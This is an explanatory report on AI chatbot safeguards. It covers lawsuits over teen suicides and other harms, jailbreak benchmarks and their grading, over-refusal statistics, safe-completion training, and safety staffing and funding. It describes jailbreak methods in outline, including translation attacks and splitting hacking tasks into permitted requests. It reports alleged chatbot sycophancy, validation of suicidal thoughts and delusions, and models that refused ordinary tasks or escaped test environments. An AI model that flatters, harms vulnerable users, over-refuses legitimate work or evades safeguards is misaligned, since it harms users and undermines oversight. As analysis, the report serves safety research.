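If a judge does not dismiss a case early, it reaches discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. For a chatbot company, these documents could include red-teaming reports, classifier scores and emails about launch dates. A report describing a problem before launch can help plaintiffs show that the company could foresee the harm. The suits also accuse developers of testing too little, so a company that avoids testing to keep such evidence from existing may still face legal risk.

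The company then settles or continues the case to a judgment. Both can be expensive, but a judgment also gives other developers some idea of what a court considers defective. Plaintiffs can also ask the court to order changes to the product, and a company may make changes much earlier to limit further claims.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI let people talk to companion chatbots, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with the chatbots. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit of its kind in the United States against an AI company.

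In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. If she had accepted the free-speech defence, suits like this might have ended before discovery.

The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to Setzer's death. Before the settlement, Character.AI had said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This blunt solution didn't depend on the chatbots behaving well in every conversation with a child, but it required the company to work out which users were under 18.

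Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company had also struggled to make money, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), filed that August, his parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. They also allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, validated his suicidal thoughts, and gave him information about methods.

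According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. An image he sent on his last night scored 0%. A system that added up the flags over several months would have had far more evidence than one that judged each message or image separately.

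The parents allege that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone, although OpenAI was already blocking requests for copyrighted text. This comparison matters legally because it suggests a safer design was available. The same argument could apply to other safeguards, because a developer that has shown it can reliably block one kind of content will find it harder to claim that it couldn't block another.

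The complaint also blames features that it says OpenAI added on purpose, including memory of personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to one week so that it could launch before a Google event.

### Did the safeguards weaken over time?

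The complaint's best evidence on long conversations comes from the document OpenAI published with GPT-5. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. According to the complaint, OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on isolated prompts while designing it for long conversations. The multi-round tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop.

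Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade.

Some decline would be likely even if the model never changed its behaviour. Suppose it handles each message about self-harm well 99% of the time, independently of the others. Over 377 such messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is

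$$1-0.99^{377} \approx 98\%.$$

At 99.9% reliability the chance is still about 31%. Replies in a real conversation aren't independent, because each depends on what came before, and one bad answer may make the next more likely. Repeated attempts also help an attacker, but a distressed user can run into the failure without looking for it.

### The circumvention defence

OpenAI answered the Raine suit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death, claiming that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing safeguards.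 Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, accused OpenAI of trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

The 100 referrals and the parents' allegations could both be accurate, since a reply can recommend a crisis line and then continue the harmful discussion. A test that checked only for a mention of the crisis line would pass that reply.

In arguing circumvention, OpenAI treats Raine somewhat like a jailbreaker. That might help the company if a jury thinks a user who works around a warning is responsible for what follows. But a maker has to design for reasonably foreseeable use, and by 2025 users had been publishing ways around ChatGPT's safeguards for more than two years. OpenAI's own red-teaming also makes it hard to argue that such workarounds were unforeseeable.

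No court has settled the question. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, while Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for it expect discovery to involve terabytes of data, so handling the cases together could save a lot of work.

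Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by late July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court the number could reach 50 or more. Swift thinks the litigation could last for years. In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

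### When someone else is the victim

Several cases concern violence or threats against people who were not using the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT validated his false belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the Soelberg estate's suit while the state court handled the Adams estate's case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

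The circumvention defence looks weaker against a claim like the Adams estate's, because the person who died had not broken any terms of use. But her estate has to connect the chatbot's words to another person's decision to kill, which may be difficult.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence becomes harder to make as a company screens conversations more carefully for danger, because it may then know more about its users.

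In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for about three weeks, after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she considered herself in immediate danger. An order to make a model respond better to delusions would be much harder to write or enforce, since anyone can tell whether a company has kept an account suspended.

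Some claims also involve medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

### State attorneys general

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly under the state's consumer-protection law. Attorneys general from eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The complaints also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

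Consumer-protection cases of this kind generally depend on whether a company misled people, so a state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. In that respect, they are more dangerous to OpenAI. They may also encourage the wrong response, since a company can reduce this risk either by improving its safeguards or by making fewer promises about safety.

Besides fines, the states have asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida had asked its court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models. The company has attributed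 the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access, so the pause is poor evidence that Florida's suit changed anything.

### Companion chatbots and Grok's images

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the companies had to describe their safeguards to an agency that can sue.

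Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

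SB 243 doesn't specify how reliable the procedure has to be after several hundred messages. The protections for minors also depend on what the company knows, which gives it little reason to find out a user's age. The private lawsuits create more pressure on both points, because a jury can consider what the company should have known.

Around the start of 2026, people misused Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women, and sometimes children, without their consent. In January, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on its social network X to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

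Many of these users had simply asked for the pictures, so better jailbreak resistance would have achieved little until xAI decided to refuse such requests. The women are separately seeking compensation through a proposed class action. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

### What a vulnerable user needs

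A developer who wants to stop a weapon-maker can refuse the request, cut off the answer and ban the account. Doing the same to someone who is suicidal could leave that person alone in a crisis. The model has to keep talking, avoid giving dangerous information and encourage the user to get help from people. It also has to avoid treating every novelist or worried parent who mentions suicide as an emergency. Even good classifiers for biological misuse do little to help with this, since their aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

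Developers therefore need tests that last as long as real conversations. Raine was eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT, according to the complaint. Testers can't learn how a model behaves after weeks of such use by asking it single questions, so they have to simulate the user or study real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

Estimating age to protect minors also restricts some adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that a system classifies 95% of minors and 95% of adults correctly. It will restrict 95 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it restricts will be adults. Five minors will still get the adult version. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age, but some will have to provide more personal information to do so.

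OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine suit. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which measured the models' replies rather than what happened to users.

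Given the timing, the lawsuit probably sped up at least some of this. But OpenAI must have devised some of its plans before the day it published them, and *Garcia* had already been a public warning to the whole industry for ten months.

### The suit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also alleges that the companies' systems proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks.

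The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community. The Raines also cite the unfair-practices law, but their case concerns one product and one death. They want damages and better protection for minors. The nonprofits' case depends much more on harm that hasn't happened yet. The nonprofits point to models that escaped test environments and attacked government websites, and to warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

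A developer facing a claim like the Raines' can reduce its future risk by fixing the product. The nonprofits are asking for a complete halt. Better safeguards would not meet that demand, although they might help persuade a judge that a halt is unnecessary. The nonprofits' suit also makes it riskier for executives to speak frankly about danger, since their warnings are now evidence against them.

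## Brand protection and catastrophe prevention as aims of refusal

The families suing OpenAI, executives who fear another embarrassment like Bing Chat, and biosecurity researchers all want chatbots with better safeguards. But they disagree about what counts as a failure, so a safeguard that satisfies one group can be almost useless to another.

| | Avoiding embarrassment | Protecting users | Preventing mass harm |
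|---|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | Pranksters and journalists, and often nobody | Usually nobody, since the person at risk is the user | A determined attacker with months to spend |
| How bad one failure is | Usually trivial, occasionally a scandal | As bad as a death | Usually harmless, but possibly thousands of deaths |
| Whether partial leaks matter | Yes, one sentence is enough for a screenshot | Yes, one dangerous detail can be enough | Less, because a weapon takes many accurate answers |
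| How many false positives are tolerable | Few, because a silly refusal is embarrassing too | Few, because a refusal can leave someone alone in a crisis | More, if they stay within a narrow subject |
| Which metric fits | Share of bad replies in ordinary use | Behaviour over long, realistic conversations | Expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak that keeps answers accurate |

The aims can conflict within a single reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the model declined to give a dose for injecting an illegal drug, then explained how to make an injection safer. Using what it calls deliberately conservative grading, Anthropic counted many such replies as harmful because of their practical detail, though a doctor who treats addiction might well consider the same reply good advice.

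### Expected loss from an insult and from weapons help

A filter can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. The expected loss from both kinds of error is

$$L = N_h f H + N_b r C,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of harmful requests, $f$ is the share that get through and $H$ is the average harm each of those does. $N_b$ is the number of harmless requests, $r$ is the false-positive rate and $C$ is the cost of each wrongful refusal.

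Suppose the developer can choose between two settings. The loose one misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, while the strict one misses 1% and blocks 1%. Each wrongful refusal annoys a customer, which costs the developer 10 cents. Out of every million requests, 1,000 are attempts to provoke an insult, and each insult costs one dollar on average because hardly anyone publishes them. One request in the million is for help with a weapon. If it succeeds, it has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so the average harm is $10 million.

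| Expected loss in dollars per million requests | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 100 + 100 = 200 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |
| Weapons help | 1,000,000 + 100 = 1,000,100 | 100,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 |

With these invented numbers, the strict setting costs an extra $900 in wrongful refusals in either case. It prevents $90 of harm from insults and $900,000 of harm from weapons, so the developer should be loose about insults and strict about weapons, even though the filters are equally accurate.

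The result for weapons depends heavily on the assumed chance of one in a thousand. If the true chance were below one in a million, the strict setting's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Trials of biological uplift therefore matter for setting a classifier's threshold as well as for deciding whether to build one.

The formula also works better for insults than for weapons. A thousand insults do roughly a thousand times the harm of one, unless one becomes a news story. One leaked answer about a virus may do no harm, while a hundred that fit together could be catastrophic, so for weapons a developer can't treat $H$ as a constant and multiply it by the number of leaks.

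### Gemini's images of people and the scope of ASL-3

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. It also apparently refused to make pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature, and apologised on 23 February (SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies*, 2024).

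In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for Gemini images that he called "embarrassing and wrong". Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people, which suits a request such as "football players", but had not allowed for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

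The Gemini scandal arose without anyone attacking the model. Google had been trying to avoid the embarrassments of earlier image generators, including violent and sexual pictures, but part of its tuning caused a new embarrassment. Refusals, which are supposed to protect a company's reputation, were part of the scandal. Better jailbreak resistance would not have helped, and might have made things worse if it had made the model even more cautious.

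The ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 have the opposite scope, because Anthropic excluded harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. The Gemini pictures would not count as a failure of those safeguards, and neither would a reporter getting the formula for sarin, even if the resulting headlines were bad.

Anthropic also handles insults and fraud, through refusal training and its usage policy. But success at protecting a brand is poor evidence of success at preventing catastrophe, and vice versa. A company could face a week of embarrassing screenshots while its weapons safeguards held, or avoid bad press for years while a universal jailbreak for biology circulated privately.

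### What jailbreak benchmarks count as harm

Researchers who compare jailbreaks need a set of forbidden requests and a way to grade the answers. Many have used AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that a language model wrote for Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper on automated attacks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of these requests are for bomb-making instructions. Another is for an eco-terrorism plan that would damage the environment, although eco-terrorists aim to protect it.

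The grading was often worse, because many papers counted an attack as successful if the model did not explicitly refuse. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and included a response that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found mostly vague or incoherent text with nothing usable about explosives.

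Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and a grader that scores each answer as

$$(1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that neither refuses nor contains anything specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. The researchers compared several graders with people's ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT's grader and the one from HarmBench, another benchmark from 2024, had almost no average error.

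Jailbreaks also seemed to make the models less capable. To measure ability separately from willingness to answer, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

This finding is reassuring about typical jailbreaks but not about the best ones. An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks and kept the best answer to each question would have averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

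The grading problem has lasted longer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests. Translating the requests into less common languages worked 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a grader used StrongREJECT's criteria. One model, Vicuna, had often just translated the request back into English.

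Nguyen and colleagues also gave the same 50 requests to Llama 2, an older model, without any jailbreak. It refused them all when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times, the stricter grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough manual check suggested 42%. The researchers had not validated their grader. They recommend reporting the severity of an answer separately from whether the model complied.

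These benchmarks fit catastrophe prevention least well in the severity of the harms they cover. StrongREJECT's categories are illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. It includes only subjects that all the major providers ban and questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes answers easy to grade and safe to publish, but even a perfect score provides almost no information about uplift, since the attacker could have found the information without a chatbot.

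### Testing for refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on all of these benchmarks, so researchers built others to detect over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe requests, many of which superficially resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench has 80,000, and among the 32 models tested, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to biology. It presents the same protein-design tasks in three versions, using a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. The researchers call the last version dual-use because the work could serve either medicine or a weapon. A separate set contains 15 requests that are openly about making something more harmful. The table shows refusal rates for six of the 19 models they tested in May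 2026, most of which now have successors.

| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refuses more often than any of the other models, but it barely distinguishes a harmless protein from a toxin. Weidener and colleagues prefer to score models by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for dual-use requests. Grok 4.20 scores highest on this measure, at 0.787. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.667 and already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that rate. Opus 4.7 also refused more than twice as many harmless requests, which lowered its score to 0.234.

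How good a score on their measure is also depends on the developer's aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only about 0.13, yet it refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and helped with most of the dual-use ones, which had a legitimate research context. A developer that wants to help vaccine researchers might consider that close to ideal, but one worried about a skilled attacker with a plausible cover story would not.

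More recent results also vary with what the testers measure. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test requests through the programming interface, and 0.34% on Claude.ai. These tests cover 16 broad policy areas and leave out the classifiers that protect the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers used Claude Fable 5 with its classifiers in the summer of 2026, it refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and labelled science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because the first measures how often the model itself refuses, while the second includes the effect of a wide safety margin around catastrophic misuse.

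### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, published in August 2025 by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, argued that training a model simply to answer or refuse works badly for dual-use subjects. The paper gives the example of a technical question about setting off a small firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered it in full but refused when asked for the same information in blunter words. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can easily disguise.

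OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider its answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. Minor violations receive intermediate safety scores, so a severe failure reduces the reward more than a mild one.

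OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example, but not detailed instructions. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, it should still refuse, even if he asks only for general information.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, safe-completion training made answers more helpful but no safer. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in biology, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.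 But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so its training in safe completions may explain only part of the difference.

In the expected-loss formula, safe completions mainly reduce $H$, the harm per failure, and $C$, the loss from a refusal, which helps with all three aims. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the approach as part of a wider move towards more useful safe answers. Its own method keeps a clear refusal and adds explanations and alternatives.

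OpenAI's results are less informative about determined attackers, because the main test used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and graders judged each answer by itself. Someone with a long project can combine many acceptable answers. Anthropic's outside testers tried something similar with Claude Fable 5.1, splitting hacking tasks into requests that its policy allows. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical attack steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable.

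### Does calling all of this "safety" mislead?

Companies use the word "safety" for stopping slurs, protecting suicidal users and keeping people from making weapons. One objection is that this lets a company present ordinary content moderation as progress against catastrophe. People who resent a chatbot's prim refusals could also come to distrust safeguards against biological misuse, because both are called safety.

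There is some evidence of such distrust over another restriction, Anthropic's limit on how much Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* objects to Anthropic "aggressively framing this as a pure safety mechanism". The limit affected only 0.03% of queries, but the post argues that far more users might suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd, and that this suspicion would do more damage than the limit itself.

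The best defence of the broad label is that the same tools serve every aim. Anthropic adapted the methods behind its biological classifiers to extortion and explosives, and engineers who learn to stop role-play jailbreaks from producing slurs also learn something about stopping them from producing weapons advice. But the tools help only on the subjects where a company applies them, and the UK AI Security Institute found one model far easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology.

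The defence therefore justifies using the same tools for both aims, but not combining them in one score. Anthropic reported that in its September tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API, down from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the drop came from questions about illegal drugs, and the tests left out the production classifiers. A reader who saw only the lower "safety" score might think that the model had become more useful to terrorists, which these tests could not have shown.

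## Effects on hiring, funding and research agendas

AI developers have staffed their safeguards teams partly with former social network moderators and partly with researchers who specialised in breaking machine-learning systems. More recently, they have added experts on explosives, chemicals and nuclear weapons.

### Moderators and professional attackers

Dave Willner was OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces a platform's rules. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023) dates his appointment to February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. Willner had started at Facebook in 2008, where he joined the original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He then did a similar job at Airbnb. OpenAI was already selling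 access to GPT-3 when it hired him, so it wanted someone with his experience before the public started posting jailbreaks.

Willner left in July 2023, citing the job's pressures on his family life. He later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*. Moderators' experience is useful for this kind of work because Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, like moderation, begin with written rules about what to allow.

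Nicholas Carlini did academic research on attacks before joining Google after his PhD in 2018. He moved to Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) complains that Google DeepMind's leadership had made it much harder to publish security research. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of leading models before their release. He had also considered a university job and starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders. His skills were in demand, but he doesn't mention jailbreak headlines or new laws as reasons for the move.

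Later that year Dave Orr, previously director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, became Anthropic's head of safeguards. Carlini had planned to stay at Anthropic for a year, but he was still involved in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"*, passed on a report that Carlini and Orr were meeting Commerce Department officials during the dispute over Fable 5.

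Zico Kolter was one of the researchers who developed the automated attacks of July 2023 and showed that ChatGPT's fixes didn't hold. He kept his post at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Gray Swan AI, the security company that later ran a contest with the UK institute. In August 2024 he joined the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Rival developers also hire from each other. OpenAI recruited its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports. Such moves suggest that experienced people are scarce, but they don't increase the number of people working in the field.

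### Job advertisements and team sizes

After publishing its first constitutional classifiers in early 2025, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team and named ten people on it, including its leader, Mrinank Sharma. The team would study jailbreak robustness, automated red-teaming and monitoring, to address both misuse and misalignment. A broader Safeguards organisation builds and runs the defences. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists that organisation's specialities as policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

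Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his letter on how hard it is to let values govern actions, both for himself and within the organisation. NDTV called the letter "rather cryptic". The letter is poor evidence that Anthropic was neglecting jailbreak research, since only a few weeks earlier the company had published classifiers that needed much less compute.

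Much of the later hiring was for experts in particular harms. In March 2026 Anthropic was looking for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI had a similar job open, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). By July Anthropic had 32 openings in misuse prevention, including one for an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) puts the pay for these jobs in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. OpenAI was offering between $295,000 and $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

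These advertisements are good evidence that companies expect misuse to require a lot of work, because a company would not need a full-time nuclear analyst just to keep a chatbot polite. But they don't show that the companies filled the jobs, and some of the 32 openings may have been to replace people who left.

Total safety headcounts are hard to establish. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. Four months earlier, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Both figures could be about right if Olson counted fewer kinds of job. An analyst who reviews suspicious accounts, for example, works on safety but doesn't research jailbreaks. The research team of 2025 had ten members, so most of Anthropic's hundreds of safety staff probably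 run safeguards, enforce rules or do something else.

### The staff Anthropic moved in 2026

Anthropic doubled its cyber-safeguards staff in the month before it launched Fable 5. It said the extra people came "from various teams" but did not say which teams or how many people, so the size of the commitment is unclear.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a campaign in early April to harden its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning, which make models more capable, to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

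Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the two efforts overlapped. Anthropic doesn't say that the cyber-safeguards staff were part of the larger campaign. If they were, much of the work set aside was probably on product features and model training. That would be a real but mostly temporary sacrifice for a company with fierce competitors.

Some of the new work will last longer. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping even one person on duty at all times takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts.

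Safety projects also compete with each other for staff and resources. In May 2026 Anthropic delayed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September to free staff and resources for another of its published safety goals, which it expected to bring a larger safety benefit. Anthropic was unusually open about this trade-off, but it wasn't a choice between work on jailbreaks and work on misalignment.

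### Grants, prizes and acquisitions

Funding from outside the developers' own budgets has come from charities, governments, industry and security companies. The table lists some of the larger or better-documented sums.

| Date | Who paid | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, with charities | Over $10 million | Red-teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities |
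| December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Alignment of AI that is more capable than people |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder | About $40 million planned over five months | 21 areas of technical safety research, including jailbreaks |
| Spring 2025 | Sponsors of Gray Swan's contest with the UK institute | About $170,000 in prizes | Attacks on AI agents |
| September 2025 | F5, a security company | $180 million | Buying CalypsoAI, a start-up that tests and guards AI systems |
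| February 2026 | The UK institute and its partners | £27 million | Alignment research |

OpenAI's grants and the British programme were for alignment, and Open Philanthropy grouped jailbreaks with unintentional misalignment as a single topic in its call. A researcher could therefore get money to study jailbreaks from a funder who cared mostly about models with the wrong goals, so these grants are not evidence that funders abandoned misalignment for misuse.

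The contest shows that prizes can buy attacks cheaply. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The prizes came to roughly 10 cents per attempt, or less than $3 per success, because most attempts earned nothing.

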